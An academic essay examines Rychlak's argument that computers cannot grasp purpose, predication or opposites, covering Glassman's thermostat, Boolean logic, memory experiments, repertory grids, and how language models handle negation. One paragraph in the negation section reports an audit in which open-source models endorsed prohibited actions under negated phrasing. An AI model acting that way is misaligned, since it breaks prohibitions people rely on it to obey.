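4. People grasp a meaning together with its opposite, which Rychlak called oppositionality. A machine's logic keeps the two apart.

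### The four causes

Rychlak took his notion of purpose from Aristotle, who distinguished four kinds of cause. Suppose a woman walks to a shop to buy milk. The material cause of her walk is the stuff involved in it, such as muscle and bone. The efficient cause is whatever produces each movement, such as the nerve signal that makes a muscle contract. The formal cause is the pattern of the whole walk, including her route. The final cause is the walk's purpose, which is to get milk, and explaining something by its final cause is called teleology.

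In the seventeenth century Francis Bacon argued that physical science should do without final causes, or purposes. Saying that bones exist to hold up the flesh, for example, adds nothing to an account of bones. Rychlak agreed about bones, but pointed out that Bacon still allowed final causes in some descriptions of human experience. Psychologists had excluded them there too. In their experiments they vary one thing and measure the effect on another, and Rychlak thought they had mistaken this feature of their method for a fact about people. In The Journal of Mind and Behavior (1993) he argued that psychology had only machine models to offer because it relied entirely on efficient causes. He proposed replacing the term "response" with "telosponse", something a person does for the sake of a meaning he or she has accepted. If a patient changes his behaviour by faithfully repeating the steps of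 a training programme, Rychlak gave most of the credit to the patient for taking on the aim, rather than to the programme.

### Glassman's thermostat

Engineers were building devices that seem to pursue goals long before 1991, and Rychlak had already argued about them with Robert Glassman, a psychologist at Lake Forest College in Illinois. In *Free Will Has a Neural Substrate*, a review in the journal *Zygon* of an earlier book by Rychlak, Glassman (1983) objected to the book's treatment of feedback. Rychlak had written that feedback means control by actual rather than expected performance. Glassman replied that this left out the essential feature of feedback, that the device keeps adjusting itself until its performance meets the expected standard.

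Glassman's example was the heating in his house. When the house grows cold, a strip of metal in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, and the furnace lights. As the house warms up, the strip bends back and the furnace goes out. When Glassman himself grows cold, cells at the base of his brain change their rate of firing. As a result he shivers, the blood vessels in his hands and feet narrow, and he wants to put on a sweater or turn up the thermostat. In both cases each event causes the next, yet the whole sequence tends towards a certain temperature. Glassman concluded that the same behaviour can have a causal description and a purposive one, and that the choice between them depends on what the investigator wants to know. He thought brain researchers badly needed the purposive kind, because nobody could understand the mind by starting from facts about single nerve cells.

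In *Free Will as Transcending the Unidirectional Neural Substrate*, Rychlak replied later that year that Glassman had repeated the mistake about the bones. Glassman had a purpose, which was to explain something, but the mechanism he was looking at had none. Rychlak applied this to both the furnace and the body's regulation of its own heat.

The comparison with bones is not quite fair. A bone does nothing different when the flesh needs more support, whereas a thermostat set to 20 degrees does one thing at 15 and another at 21, and will run the furnace for longer if someone leaves a window open. An observer discovers this behaviour in the device rather than projecting it onto the device. Rychlak was right that this is a very minimal goal, since a thermostat doesn't want warmth for any reason and somebody else chose the setting. But nobody chose the setting for human body heat, and Rychlak found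 no purpose there either. His line therefore separates regulation from reasoning rather than machines from living things, and he still needed to show that reasoning could not consist of a great deal of regulation.

His reason was that a machine never questions its own program. Following Aristotle, he distinguished demonstrative reasoning, which starts from premises the reasoner takes as true, from dialectical reasoning, which starts with a choice between conflicting premises. He held that people can do both, while computers can only reason demonstratively. A person can take any premise, think of its opposite and decide to act on that instead, and Rychlak identified free will with this ability. When a computer appeared to reflect, he argued, it was only running another subroutine.

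Glassman had already granted that subroutines amount to a rudimentary form of judgement, and had added that people cannot inspect the grounds of all their own thoughts. A program can also examine and rewrite parts of itself, because a computer stores programs in the same form as any other data. The procedure that does the examining goes unexamined while it runs, but a person who doubts one belief also has to rely on others. Rychlak's self-described acid test of free will was whether the agent could have brought about a different outcome even if everything up to the choice had been exactly the same. A program that uses a source of random numbers can produce different outcomes from the same history. Rychlak would not have called that freedom, since he complained that Glassman had reduced free will to statistical unpredictability. He required the different outcome to be brought about for a purpose,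 so the test cannot show whether a machine has purposes until we have settled what a purpose is.

### The reasoner's point of view

Rychlak called a description "extraspective" if it takes an onlooker's point of view, and "introspective" if it takes that of the person it describes. An onlooker sees the woman walk towards the shop, but has to see the situation as she does to know that she is going for milk rather than to get away from her family. Rychlak thought that Glassman, like most psychologists, had tried to find purpose while looking only from the outside.

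This is good advice for a psychologist, but it shows little about computers. The point of view is a feature of the description, not of the thing described. A physiologist can describe the woman's walk from the outside even though she wants milk. Similarly, engineers' describing computers from the outside doesn't settle whether a computer could have a point of view, a question Searle had asked directly. Rychlak discussed the Chinese room at the start of his book and argued that the man in it doesn't understand because he isn't asserting anything. This supports Searle's conclusion but adds little to the argument for it.

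People are also worse at explaining their own behaviour than Rychlak's second point suggests. Glassman cited experiments in which people could not identify ordinary things that had influenced their responses, and had to guess at their own reasons much as they would guess at a stranger's. Rychlak could answer that a person may be wrong about what influenced her and still know what she wanted. That seems true, but then the explanation includes both her aim and the outside influences, which is roughly what Glassman had proposed.

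### Sushi in a circle and sushi in a network

Vaughn illustrated predication with the sentence "sushi is Japanese". One can draw this as a small circle for sushi inside a large circle for Japanese things. The meaning passes from the large circle to the small one, because the speaker uses the broader idea to say something about the narrower one. A circle for tamales would lie outside the large circle, and a circle for automobiles would lie partly inside it, since some automobiles are Japanese. The speaker could also have placed sushi in the circle of things people eat, or in many others, and in Rychlak's view the speaker chooses which circle to use.

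A mediation theorist would use a network to represent the same knowledge. "Sushi" is a point with one line running to "Japanese" and another to "eaten". These lines form because the words have arrived together, and they grow stronger the more often and the closer together the words arrive. The network passes on combinations of what it has received, but no one has placed one idea under another. Rychlak (1988), in *Predicational versus mediational theorizing in psychology*, compared this kind of process to a lever or a thermostat.

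These are two different theories of memory, and Rychlak and his students ran experiments to decide between them. But a computer can use either, so the difference between them doesn't distinguish people from computers. A programmer can record that sushi lies inside the class of Japanese things, that tamales lie outside it and that automobiles overlap it. One more rule will make the program apply to sushi whatever holds for all Japanese things, but not the reverse. That gives the program the direction of meaning that Rychlak found missing from networks. On his account, it still lacks someone who chose to think of sushi as Japanese rather than as food. Choosing one predicate over another takes a purpose, so the third point depends on the first.

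The circles also illustrate the fourth point, opposition. Drawing a circle around the Japanese things marks off everything that is not Japanese as well. In The Journal of Mind and Behavior (1989), Albert Bugaj and Rychlak described the wider context of meaning as "intrinsically oppositional".

### The argument from exclusive "or"

Hayes and Ford picked out the fourth point for one of their mock awards, and it is the only one of the four that attributes a definite technical limit to computers. In the 1991 book the argument runs as follows:

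1. When a program runs, the software and the hardware are effectively one thing, so the program takes on the nature of the hardware.
2. The hardware works by Boolean algebra, in which "or" means "either x or y, but not both". Rychlak called this hard disjunction.
3. People also use a soft disjunction, in which a meaning stays connected to its opposite and leads the mind towards it.
4. So no program can grasp a meaning together with its opposite.

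The second step is a mistake about logic. A job advertisement that asks for French or German uses an inclusive "or", because people who speak both can apply, but the "or" in a set menu that offers soup or salad is normally exclusive, since diners can have only one. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the two differ only when both parts are 1, in which case the inclusive "or" gives 1 and the exclusive "or" gives 0.

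| x | y | x or y (inclusive) | x or y (exclusive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disjunction* defines "or" inclusively, as do Boolean algebra textbooks. It adds that this "or" and "not" are together enough to define every other connective of the same kind, including exclusive "or".

Engineers can build both the inclusive and the exclusive "or" from a single type of component, the NAND gate. This is a small circuit with two inputs, and its output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. If x goes into both inputs, the output is "not x". The inclusive "or" takes three gates. One produces "not x", another produces "not y", and the third combines these two outputs. The exclusive "or" takes four gates. The first combines x and y to produce m in the table below, the second combines x with m, the third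 combines y with m, and the fourth combines the outputs of the second and third.

| x | y | m = x NAND y | x NAND m | y NAND m | final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Hardware built only from exclusive "or" gates would indeed be severely limited. Changing one input to an exclusive "or" always changes the output, whatever the other input is. So however many of these gates a builder connects, changing any one of the original inputs will either always change the final output or never change it. By contrast, changing one input to an inclusive "or" changes the output only when the other input is 0, and changing one input to an "and" changes it only when the other is 1. A computer needs "and" to carry a digit when it adds 1 and 1, so a machine of the kind Rychlak described could not add numbers.

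His first step is partly right, because a running program is just the hardware at work. But it is a fallacy of composition to conclude that the program shares the limits of a single gate, since a whole need not have the limits of its parts. A switch is either on or off, but eight switches have 2⁸ = 256 settings between them, enough for a smooth scale of greys from black to white. A program can also store both sides of a question with the reasons for each, although every switch is in a single position.

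If the step were sound, it would also count against people. A nerve cell at any moment either fires or does not, so a brain made of such cells would be unable to grasp opposites. Rychlak couldn't reply that the mind is separate from the brain, because he had told Glassman that he rejected that view. He thought the same energy at work in certain brain cells might produce both sides of a meaning.

### How Boole himself read "or"

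Rychlak's reading of Boolean algebra has some basis in history, but not enough to support it. George Boole, an English mathematician who taught in Cork, published *The Laws of Thought* in 1854. He used letters for classes of things and wrote xy for the things that belong to both x and y. He also wrote x + y for the two classes taken together, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Boole*, he defined this sum only for classes with no members in common.

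If x is the class of people who speak French and y the class of people who speak German, then x + y has no meaning for Boole as long as somebody speaks both. With 1 for belonging to a class and 0 for not belonging, a person who speaks both languages would count as 1 + 1 = 2, which is neither 1 nor 0. So Boole's plus sign was not an exclusive "or", which would have given 0 for that person.

He could still express both meanings. The formula x + y(1 − x) adds the German speakers who don't speak French to the French speakers. Someone who speaks both counts as 1 + 1 × 0 = 1, which is the inclusive result. The formula expands to x + y − xy, which the encyclopedia lists among the key expressions in Boole's work. The list also contains x + y − 2xy, which is the exclusive "or" because it gives 0 for someone who speaks both languages.

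The algebra that computer engineers use came later. William Stanley Jevons introduced an early version in 1864, with an inclusive plus sign, and Boole rejected it in their correspondence. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce later called the modern version "Boolean algebra", and the name spread from Harvard after about 1900. Burris (2023), in *Discovering An Algebra of Classes in the Algebra of Numbers*, warns that it is a mistake to try to understand Boole's own system as Boolean algebra. Rychlak made something like the reverse mistake when he attributed a restriction resembling Boole's to modern hardware.

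### Opposites in meaning

A defender of Rychlak can drop the argument about hardware and say that oppositionality was never a matter of truth tables. *Children's Understanding of Oppositionality* (Feldmann, 1994), a thesis that acknowledges its debt to Rychlak's theory, supplies the definitions this reply needs. "White" is merely different from "cold", because ice cream can be both, and calling it white implies nothing about its temperature. "Hot" is the opposite of "cold", so calling the ice cream cold excludes its being hot and also directs the listener's thoughts toward "hot". Similarly, saying that John is not reliable implies that he is unreliable. Rychlak thought that opposite meanings set each other's limits, as justice and injustice do. In his view, children don't learn opposites separately, because they could not learn what "cold" means without some implicit understanding of "hot".

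The repaired argument makes a correct point about logic. A logician treats "cold" as just a letter, and "not cold" applies to hot soup, lukewarm soup and the number seven. A truth table doesn't show that the opposite of "cold" is "hot" rather than "white". But saying that computers are limited to exclusive "or" doesn't help the argument, because exclusion is part of what Feldmann means by an opposite. A program can store "hot" and "cold" as a pair, with a rule that nothing is both but things can be neither, as lukewarm soup is, and use the pair to go from one idea to the other.

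Rychlak would have replied that the programmer had supplied the pair and the program only passed it on. Language models make this reply harder to defend, because nobody gives them a list of opposites. Their training relies on how often words occur near one another, and Rychlak considered frequency and closeness the materials of mediation. Yet they can name a word's opposite and draw the implication about John. He could still say that they pass on oppositions that human writers drew, but that is a claim about where the ability came from, and children also hear many opposites from other people.

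Rychlak made a stronger point in passing when he told Glassman that opposites are not the same for everyone. He gave no example, but some people would call "lazy" the opposite of "ambitious", while others would say "contented". Rychlak had studied under George Kelly, who built a psychology on such personal distinctions. If oppositionality means this, a machine would have to arrive at opposites that reflect its own situation, not just the usual ones in the language.

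### Formal models of dialectic

Several people have tried to describe how a mechanism might do this. Glassman suggested that every pattern of activity in the brain produces a "negative image" of itself in some other region. In support, he noted that active cells in many parts of the nervous system suppress their neighbours, and that many regions connect to others point by point, like a map. He offered the idea as an illustration and said it was far from a complete explanation. Rychlak objected that it explained the dialectic away, since people differ in their opposites. But the connections between two regions could differ from one brain to another, especially if experience shapes them, and then the negative images would differ too.

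Exclusive "or" can represent a clash of ideas. Suppose a family is choosing between a cheap, lazy holiday by the sea and a cheap, strenuous one in the mountains. The exclusive "or" picks out the features that belong to only one plan, "lazy" and "strenuous", which are what the family disagrees about. Its negation picks out the feature both plans share, "cheap", along with every feature that neither plan has, and a compromise might come from these. Someone still has to decide which features to list.

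*Artificial Intelligence Inheriting the Historical Crisis in Psychology* (El Maouch and Jin, 2022) goes further, because in its scheme the opposites come from the machine's goals. El Maouch and Jin share Rychlak's low opinion of formal logic as a model of thought and draw on Hegel and the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. But they conclude that engineers should build machines that work by contradiction, which Rychlak had concluded was impossible.

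El Maouch and Jin give the example of a robot that wants to move forward and finds an object in its way. The scheme combines the robot's present state (its attempt to move, what its sensors detect and a negative emotion) with the state it wants but isn't in. This contradiction gives the robot the meaning "I am blocked". If it then finds a way round, the contradiction disappears, a positive emotion follows, and the robot has the contrasting meaning "free". The solution becomes a goal for next time. Once the robot has met several objects that stop it in the same way, it can group them together as obstacles, and it learns the word only after that. El Maouch and Jin extend the method to curiosity, which they treat as a need to run into new contradictions.

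They call the scheme preliminary, and engineers still have to supply the original desires and decide what counts as satisfying them. But it meets part of Rychlak's demand. "Blocked" and "free" are opposites for this robot because of what it was doing, and a robot with other desires would divide the same room differently.

Rychlak would have recognised how the robot works, though, because it compares its current state with its target state and acts until they match, as Glassman's thermostat does. He would have said again that the only purposes involved were its builders'. So the fourth point, like the third, depends on whether a mechanism can have a purpose of its own, and his position on that had a gap. He asked brain researchers to look for a pattern of activity containing both "this" and "not this", and he thought the way the brain works might account for it. If they found such a pattern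 in nerve cells, he would need a further reason to think that no other material could carry it.

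## Rychlak's memory experiments and what they show

Unlike most of AI's critics, Rychlak tested his theory on people. If people think by placing things under broader ideas and by holding opposites together, as he proposed, then opposites should be easy to learn, and a broader idea should help people remember a narrower one. He and his students at Loyola looked for both effects.

### Learning opposites

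Vaughn describes a 1986 experiment in which people learned nonsense syllables from sentences such as "HIB is always VIC", "HIB is sometimes YAT", "HIB is never QIN" and "HIB is opposite JOQ". When they had to supply the partners of HIB, they did best with its "opposite". Nonsense syllables were a good choice because, unlike "hot" and "cold", HIB and JOQ were not already familiar as a pair. However, "opposite" may have been easier to remember just because it was the only one of the four terms that didn't describe frequency.

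Rychlak and three colleagues published four more experiments in 1989. In the first, 80 people recognised opposites as readily as synonyms. In the second, people used opposition to solve a problem as readily as they used the order in which things appeared. In the third, 54 people improved with practice at recognising the opposite meaning of a sentence they had seen earlier. In the fourth, 21 people looked for either opposite or non-opposite meanings, and decided about opposites at least as fast. Feldmann adds that, in work by the same group, people at first learned identical words slightly faster than opposites, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared with repetition.

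So people handle opposites easily, and defenders of computational psychology could accept that. Rychlak's claim was that opposition is part of the process of thinking and not something people learn. Their speed with opposites can't establish that, because people are also quick at things they have learned well. An experiment from 1991 has a similar weakness. People who were given the word "past" recalled more opposites, such as "current", than irrelevant words, such as "calm". A network of associations would produce the same result, since "past" is much more closely related to "current" than to "calm".

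Rychlak regarded liking and disliking as a basic opposition that people bring to everything they learn. He found that people learned nonsense syllables they liked faster than ones they disliked, even when the syllables had equally strong associations. In an experiment by Ulasevich in 1991, people learned to complete eight sentences such as "When it comes to dancing, John is ...", half of them with a compliment and half with a criticism. They knew the tone of the missing word, favourable or unfavourable, before they knew the word. Guessing alone could produce this result, because a guess has an even chance of getting the tone right and a much smaller chance of getting the word right. But their wrong answers usually had the right tone too, so they had learned something about the tone separately from the word.

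### Cueing a forgotten sentence

In the experiments on predication, people read a list of 24 sentences, such as "A tennis racket can be used as ...", once and recalled as many as they could. The experimenters then gave them either the subject ("tennis racket") or the predicate ("spaghetti strainer") of each sentence as a reminder. Rychlak expected the predicate to work better, because it supplies the broader idea under which the reader had placed the subject. In three experiments published in 1993, with 164 people in all, predicates helped people recall more of the forgotten sentences. A fourth experiment removed the grammar by having 48 people learn groups of three words on a common topic. The word with the broadest meaning helped them recall twice as many forgotten groups as the narrower words did.

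Rychlak's student Lang (1996), in *Predicational Organization and Its Enhancement of Memory*, found the effect with metaphors. She gave 106 students 24 metaphors such as "A tree is an umbrella", each with one sentence about the subject ("A tree provides shelter") and one about the predicate ("An umbrella gives protection"). The students put each set of three sentences in the order that made most sense to them, then completed the metaphors from a single word. They completed an average of 6.52 out of 12 when that word was the predicate and 5.61 when it was the subject. The difference was small but statistically reliable. Lang also expected students to do better still if they had put the sentence about the predicate first and then received the predicate as a cue. The results were in that direction but were not statistically significant.

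Lang also reports support from outside Rychlak's group. In 1987 Kroll and Schepler tested memory for similes such as "Her fiance is like a robot" and found that "robot" was the better cue.

Experiments of this kind change both the cue and the answer. A student who sees "umbrella" has to produce "tree", and a student who sees "tree" has to produce "umbrella", so the difference in recall may arise because one answer is easier to produce than the other. Lang used published word counts to control for differences between the words, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

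### Vaughn's two studies

Vaughn designed a direct contest between predication and mediation, in a thesis that Rychlak supervised. People learned nine words that fit into a grid.

| | Mexican | Japanese | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridden | burro | rickshaw | canoe |
| Worn | poncho | kimono | moccasin |
| Eaten | tamale | sushi | venison |

Some people learned the words grouped by use, some grouped by nationality and some without any grouping. A recorded voice then asked for one word at a time, with prompts such as "Name the worn item that is Indian" or "Name the Indian item that is worn", and Vaughn timed the answers. Rychlak's theory predicts that someone who had learned "moccasin" as something worn would answer faster when "worn" came last, as the predicate. Vaughn argued that mediation theories predict the reverse, because hearing the familiar category first lets people start searching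 for the word sooner.

The first study had 44 participants. The second had 23, who saw a circle, a triangle or a square in place of each category name while they were learning. This prevented them from linking the answers to a word that would reappear in the question. The table gives the average time in seconds before a correct answer.

| How people learned the words | Use last ("... that is worn") | Nationality last ("... that is Indian") |
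|---|---|---|
| By use | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| By nationality | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Without grouping | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| By use, with shapes | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| By nationality, with shapes | 1.03 | 0.87 |

Rychlak's theory predicted that people would be faster when the category they had learned by, use or nationality, came last. Instead, every group was faster when nationality came last, though the difference was significant only for those who learned without grouping and those who learned by use with shapes. The result for those who learned by use with shapes was the opposite of Rychlak's prediction and agreed with the mediation theory.

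Vaughn called the results inconclusive. The students seemed discouraged. Many did not know words such as "rickshaw" and "venison", and some thought a burro was a Mexican food. Only correct answers within three seconds counted, and for each type of question only 17 people in the first study answered all three in time. Vaughn suggested that nationality might have been the more meaningful grouping for everybody, even those who had learned the words by use. In that case the faster answers would support Rychlak after all. But if people had been faster when use came last, one could just as easily have said that use was more meaningful. Vaughn acknowledged that this explanation came after the fact, and proposed testing beforehand how meaningful the categories were.

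Two small studies that used a different task suggest that the predicate's advantage depends on the words and the task more than Rychlak's theory allows, but they don't overturn the 1993 results.

### How a program could favour the predicate

Lang wrote that models of memory based on the computer needed to explain why predicates are better cues than subjects. Such models can explain this in several ways.

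One is already present in ACT*, John Anderson's computer model of human memory and problem solving. As Vaughn explains, a cue in ACT* activates a memory more strongly if their connection is strong and few other connections compete with it. Suppose the sentence is "A brick can be used as a doorstop", all connections are equally strong, and each cue divides its activation evenly among them. If "brick" already has nine connections, to walls, chimneys and so on, it passes a tenth of its activation to the new sentence. If "doorstop" has only three, it passes on a quarter.

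That explanation works only when the predicate has fewer connections. A second program gets its direction from the way it interprets a sentence. It stores a few prominent features for each noun:

- **Umbrella:** keeps rain off, has a wide top, gives shelter, folds.
- **Tree:** has leaves, has roots, has a trunk, gives shelter.

To interpret "A tree is an umbrella", the program goes through the umbrella's features, keeps the three that are also true of trees, and stores them with the sentence. When later given a cue word, it looks up that word's prominent features and recalls any sentence stored with at least two of them. It recalls the sentence when given "umbrella", which matches all three stored features, but not when given "tree", which matches only "gives shelter". If the sentence had been "An umbrella is a tree", the program would have started from the tree's features and kept "gives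 shelter" and, if the pole counts as a trunk, "has a trunk". "Tree" would then have been the better cue.

A program can reproduce the results for groups of three words just as easily. In an invented example, a network connects "lorry" and "van" only through "vehicle", and each connection works one time in ten. Given "vehicle", the program retrieves each of the other words one time in ten, an average of 0.2 words. Given "lorry", it retrieves "vehicle" one time in ten but "van" only one time in a hundred, because two connections have to work, and the average is 0.11 words. The broadest word is nearly twice as good a cue, although the network only passes on activation.

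Nobody has shown that human memory works like any of these toy programs, but they lead to a different prediction from Rychlak's. In all of them, the advantage depends on what the particular words mean or how they are connected, whereas Vaughn says Rychlak's prediction applies regardless of the predicate's content. Other psychologists had obtained mixed results with ordinary sentences. In experiments from 1969 and 1975, the subject was a better cue than the object, which is part of the predicate. In another experiment, the object was better. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh found no difference in isolated sentences whose two nouns were equally concrete and easy to picture. These mixed results are easier to explain if content matters.

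A program could also give predicates a special role from the start. *The Predication Semantics Model* (Turner, Andreassen and colleagues, 1992) describes a computational model of how people understand and recall texts. The model sorts predicates into classes and uses a predicate's class to predict the kind of statement it is processing. According to the paper's summary, the program alternates between taking in statements and reducing their number, while trying to keep a coherent set in working memory. The work shows that a psychologist could take predicates seriously and still write a program, although it did not test Rychlak's cueing effect.

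Rychlak's more general reason for rejecting such models, given in *Memory: A Logical Learning Theory Account* (1996), was that time is irrelevant when a broader meaning extends to a narrower one, whereas mediation is a sequence of causes and effects. But time is also irrelevant to what a program calculates. The sum of 2 and 2 is 4 however long a computer takes to add them. He could also have said that the programs above imitate the results of predication without meaning anything. That may be so, but recall scores are results too. If a program that reproduces them doesn't count as predicating, the scores cannot show that people do something a program can't.

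### Negation and opposites in language models

Rychlak's experiments on negation led him to a more direct claim about machines. Feldmann quotes one of his test sentences: "Karen's face reflected an emotional mood, but it was not happiness." People tended to conclude that Karen was sad rather than bored. In 1996 Rychlak and a colleague reported a similar tendency towards the opposite when 136 people explained somebody's behaviour and when 85 people changed an opinion. They argued that traditional computing models, because of their Boolean assumptions, could not distinguish a conclusion based on something certain from one based on something uncertain.

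The Boolean "not" gives no reason to prefer "sad" to "bored". But a program that also stores pairs of opposites could select "sad" and mark the conclusion as a guess.

Language models have to learn such pairs from text, which is hard for opposites. "Hot" and "cold" both occur with soup, baths and weather, so a method that compares words only by the words that appear near them will treat the two much like synonyms. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that simple measures of similarity between a model's internal representations don't distinguish opposites from synonyms. But a simple classifier trained on the same representations could detect opposites even in small models, and almost perfectly in a Llama model. This shows that the models contain the information, but it doesn't show that they use it.

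Simpler methods can learn opposites too. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), a method that gives each word the same set of numbers in every sentence did better on opposites than three language models, possibly because opposition depends partly on the particular words. People pair "hot" with "cold" more readily than with "chilly", for example.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, handle phrases such as "not gas". The models suppressed ideas related to gas, but they relied more on building a representation of the whole phrase that favours liquids and solids. This resembles what people did with Karen's mood, in that the negation directs the model towards something else as well as ruling something out.

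Models also make mistakes with negation that a competent speaker would rarely make. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy on questions with the same meaning differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the word "not". It also cites Elkins and Chun's audit of ethical decisions, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 percent of the time under simple negation and every time under compound negation. In tests from 2023, larger models were sometimes less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, though training models to follow instructions reduced the problem. Researchers are still improving the tests. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), they negated questions from existing benchmarks by fixed rules and had people and language models check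 the results.

These failures are serious for anyone who relies on such a model to obey a prohibition. But they don't support Rychlak's view that a machine cannot grasp a meaning together with its opposite. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the wrong answers to components in the later layers that favour shortcuts, while other components were processing the negation correctly. When they switched off the shortcut components, the models answered far more questions correctly.

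## Personal construct theory as a computable account of reasoning

Rychlak's teacher, George Kelly, was an American clinical psychologist whose theory treats pairs of opposites as central to human thinking. By 1991, when Rychlak published his case against AI, psychologists and engineers had been writing programs based on Kelly's theory for about ten years. Two of them, Kenneth Ford and Jack Adams-Webber, wrote a paper with Patrick Hayes in 1992 that defended both AI and Kelly's theory, so both sides now claimed that the theory supported them.

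### People as scientists

In the 1930s Kelly ran travelling psychology clinics in Kansas. Gaines and Shaw recount that he thought Freud's writing was nonsense when he first read it, but later found that Freudian interpretations helped many of his clients. But he grew uncomfortable with them and began to make up his own, some deliberately preposterous. He required only that an explanation fit the facts the client thought crucial and suggest a different way of approaching the future. Many of his explanations worked, though the wilder ones did not.

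Kelly's principle of constructive alternativism is that people can always interpret an event in more than one way. He considered an interpretation better than its rivals if it led to better predictions. Kelly (1992), in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs*, a reissue of the first volume of his main work of 1955, presumes that the universe really exists and that people are gradually coming to understand it.

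Kelly observed that psychologists liked to describe their own aim as predicting and controlling events, yet described the people in their experiments as driven by urges and appetites. He proposed to treat everybody as a scientist who forms hypotheses about what will happen, acts on them and revises them when they fail. Kelly argued that people can discover their mistakes even though they interpret the results for themselves, because they usually judge a result by a different distinction from the one they used to predict it. For example, a man may bet on a horse because it is black and he has just won at poker with a black hand, but he will listen to the judges to find out whether it won.

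Kelly was fond of geometry and modelled his theory on Euclid, as Shaw and Gaines explain in *Kelly's "Geometry of Psychological Space" and Its Significance for Cognitive Modeling*. The theory has one postulate and eleven corollaries. The postulate is that "a person's processes are psychologically channelized by the ways in which he anticipates events". In other words, people's expectations shape what they notice, think and do.

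Under the construction corollary, people anticipate events by "construing their replications". No event happens twice, so to expect anything, a person has to pick out some respect in which the future will repeat the past. A commuter who expects tomorrow's train to be late is treating it as a repeat of this morning's train, although the date is different and the driver and most of the passengers may be too.

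Someone who picks out a respect in which things are alike is using what Kelly called a construct, a way in which at least two things are alike and differ from a third. His dichotomy corollary is that a person's system consists of a finite number of these two-poled distinctions. For example, calling two colleagues frank tells us little unless somebody else might be secretive. People also arrange their constructs in a hierarchy. *Beyond the Repertory Grid* (Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone who places "polite or rude" under "considerate or inconsiderate", and who therefore expects anyone polite to be considerate.

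According to the range corollary, a construct is useful only for a limited range of events. The construct "frank versus secretive", for example, applies to colleagues but not to teaspoons. Kelly pointed out that some systems of logic don't distinguish what contrasts with a thing from what is irrelevant to it, but he assumed that people do.

Lastly, the choice corollary replaces a theory of motivation. People choose whichever side of a construct seems to offer more scope for elaborating their system. This could explain why a man stays in a job that makes him miserable. He knows what to expect there, and if he left he might face events he had no way to anticipate.

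### Four people and two constructs

Kelly devised the repertory grid to find out which constructs a person uses. The interviewer names three people the client knows and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer gives both poles of a construct. The client then rates everyone on that construct, and the interviewer repeats the question with another three people.

Suppose a woman rates four people from 1 to 5 on two constructs.

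| | Mother | Sister | Manager | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trustworthy (1) to unreliable (5) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| B: secretive (1) to frank (5) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B reversed: frank (1) to secretive (5) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

To compare A with B, a program adds the differences between the ratings, 4 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 13. The largest possible total is 16, because the two ratings of each of the four people can differ by at most 4. The match is 1 − 13/16, or 19 percent. The program then reverses the poles of B by subtracting each rating from 6. The differences are now 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the match rises to 94 percent, which means that for this woman, trustworthy people are frank and unreliable people are secretive.

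The reversal is necessary because "secretive" came first only by accident. Ratings chosen at random would match at 60 percent on average, so 19 percent is a sign of a strong connection in the opposite direction. Four people are too few to be sure, though. One in six of the possible orders of the woman's four trustworthiness ratings would match B at least as strongly, in either direction.

This very simple program has used opposition to find a relation it would otherwise have missed. It moved from one pole of a construct to the other, which required only subtraction. This example refutes Rychlak's claim that the "or" in a computer's circuits prevents it from using opposites. But the woman supplied both poles, and the program doesn't know what either means. If she had labelled them with nonsense syllables, the match would still be 94 percent. Rychlak could instead claim that the program handles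 opposites without understanding them, but that is Searle's argument, and opposites have no special part in it.

Grids from many people also show some regularities. Adams-Webber discusses a series of experiments in which people placed themselves at the positive pole of about 75 percent of constructs, placed others at the negative pole about 37 percent of the time, and placed themselves and others at opposite poles about 37 percent of the time. If judgements about oneself and others were independent, the last figure should be about 44 percent (0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.63). People therefore seem to place others at the same pole as themselves a little more often than they would by chance, although averaging over many people and constructs could produce a gap of this size in other ways.

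### Interviewing experts by computer

Grids attracted AI researchers because expert systems needed rules, and specialists found it hard to state the rules they worked by. Usually a knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist and wrote the program. Progress was slow, partly because the engineer knew so little about the subject that the two had to work out a common vocabulary first.

As an architecture student in 1976, John Boose had tried using grids for software to help people design their own homes. At Boeing he wrote the Expertise Transfer System, which he presented in 1984. The program interviewed a specialist, built a grid, analysed it and produced rules that existing expert-system software could run. A first prototype took about two hours and didn't need a knowledge engineer, though it might still give bad advice.

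Shaw and Gaines print a contact-lens grid that shows how a program can derive rules from ratings. An expert rated 14 patients on six constructs, two of which recorded whether to prescribe soft or hard lenses. The expert recommended no lenses for the three patients with reduced tear production, which suggests a rule that such patients should not get lenses. Of the six patients with normal tears and astigmatism, four got hard lenses and the other two, who were long-sighted and no longer young, did not. A program can therefore form the rule "if tears are normal and the patient is astigmatic, prescribe hard lenses, unless the patient is long-sighted and not young", which is correct for all six.

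Large grids were harder to handle. The specialist who worked with Boose's program on faults in jet engines listed both "spark plug" and "electrical system" as possible problems, which confused some of the analysis because one is part of the other. Another grid measured 38 by 35, and its author couldn't keep track of the 1,330 ratings. Boose and Jeffrey Bradshaw later wrote Aquinas, a program that let specialists arrange the problems and constructs in hierarchies and look at one small grid at a time.

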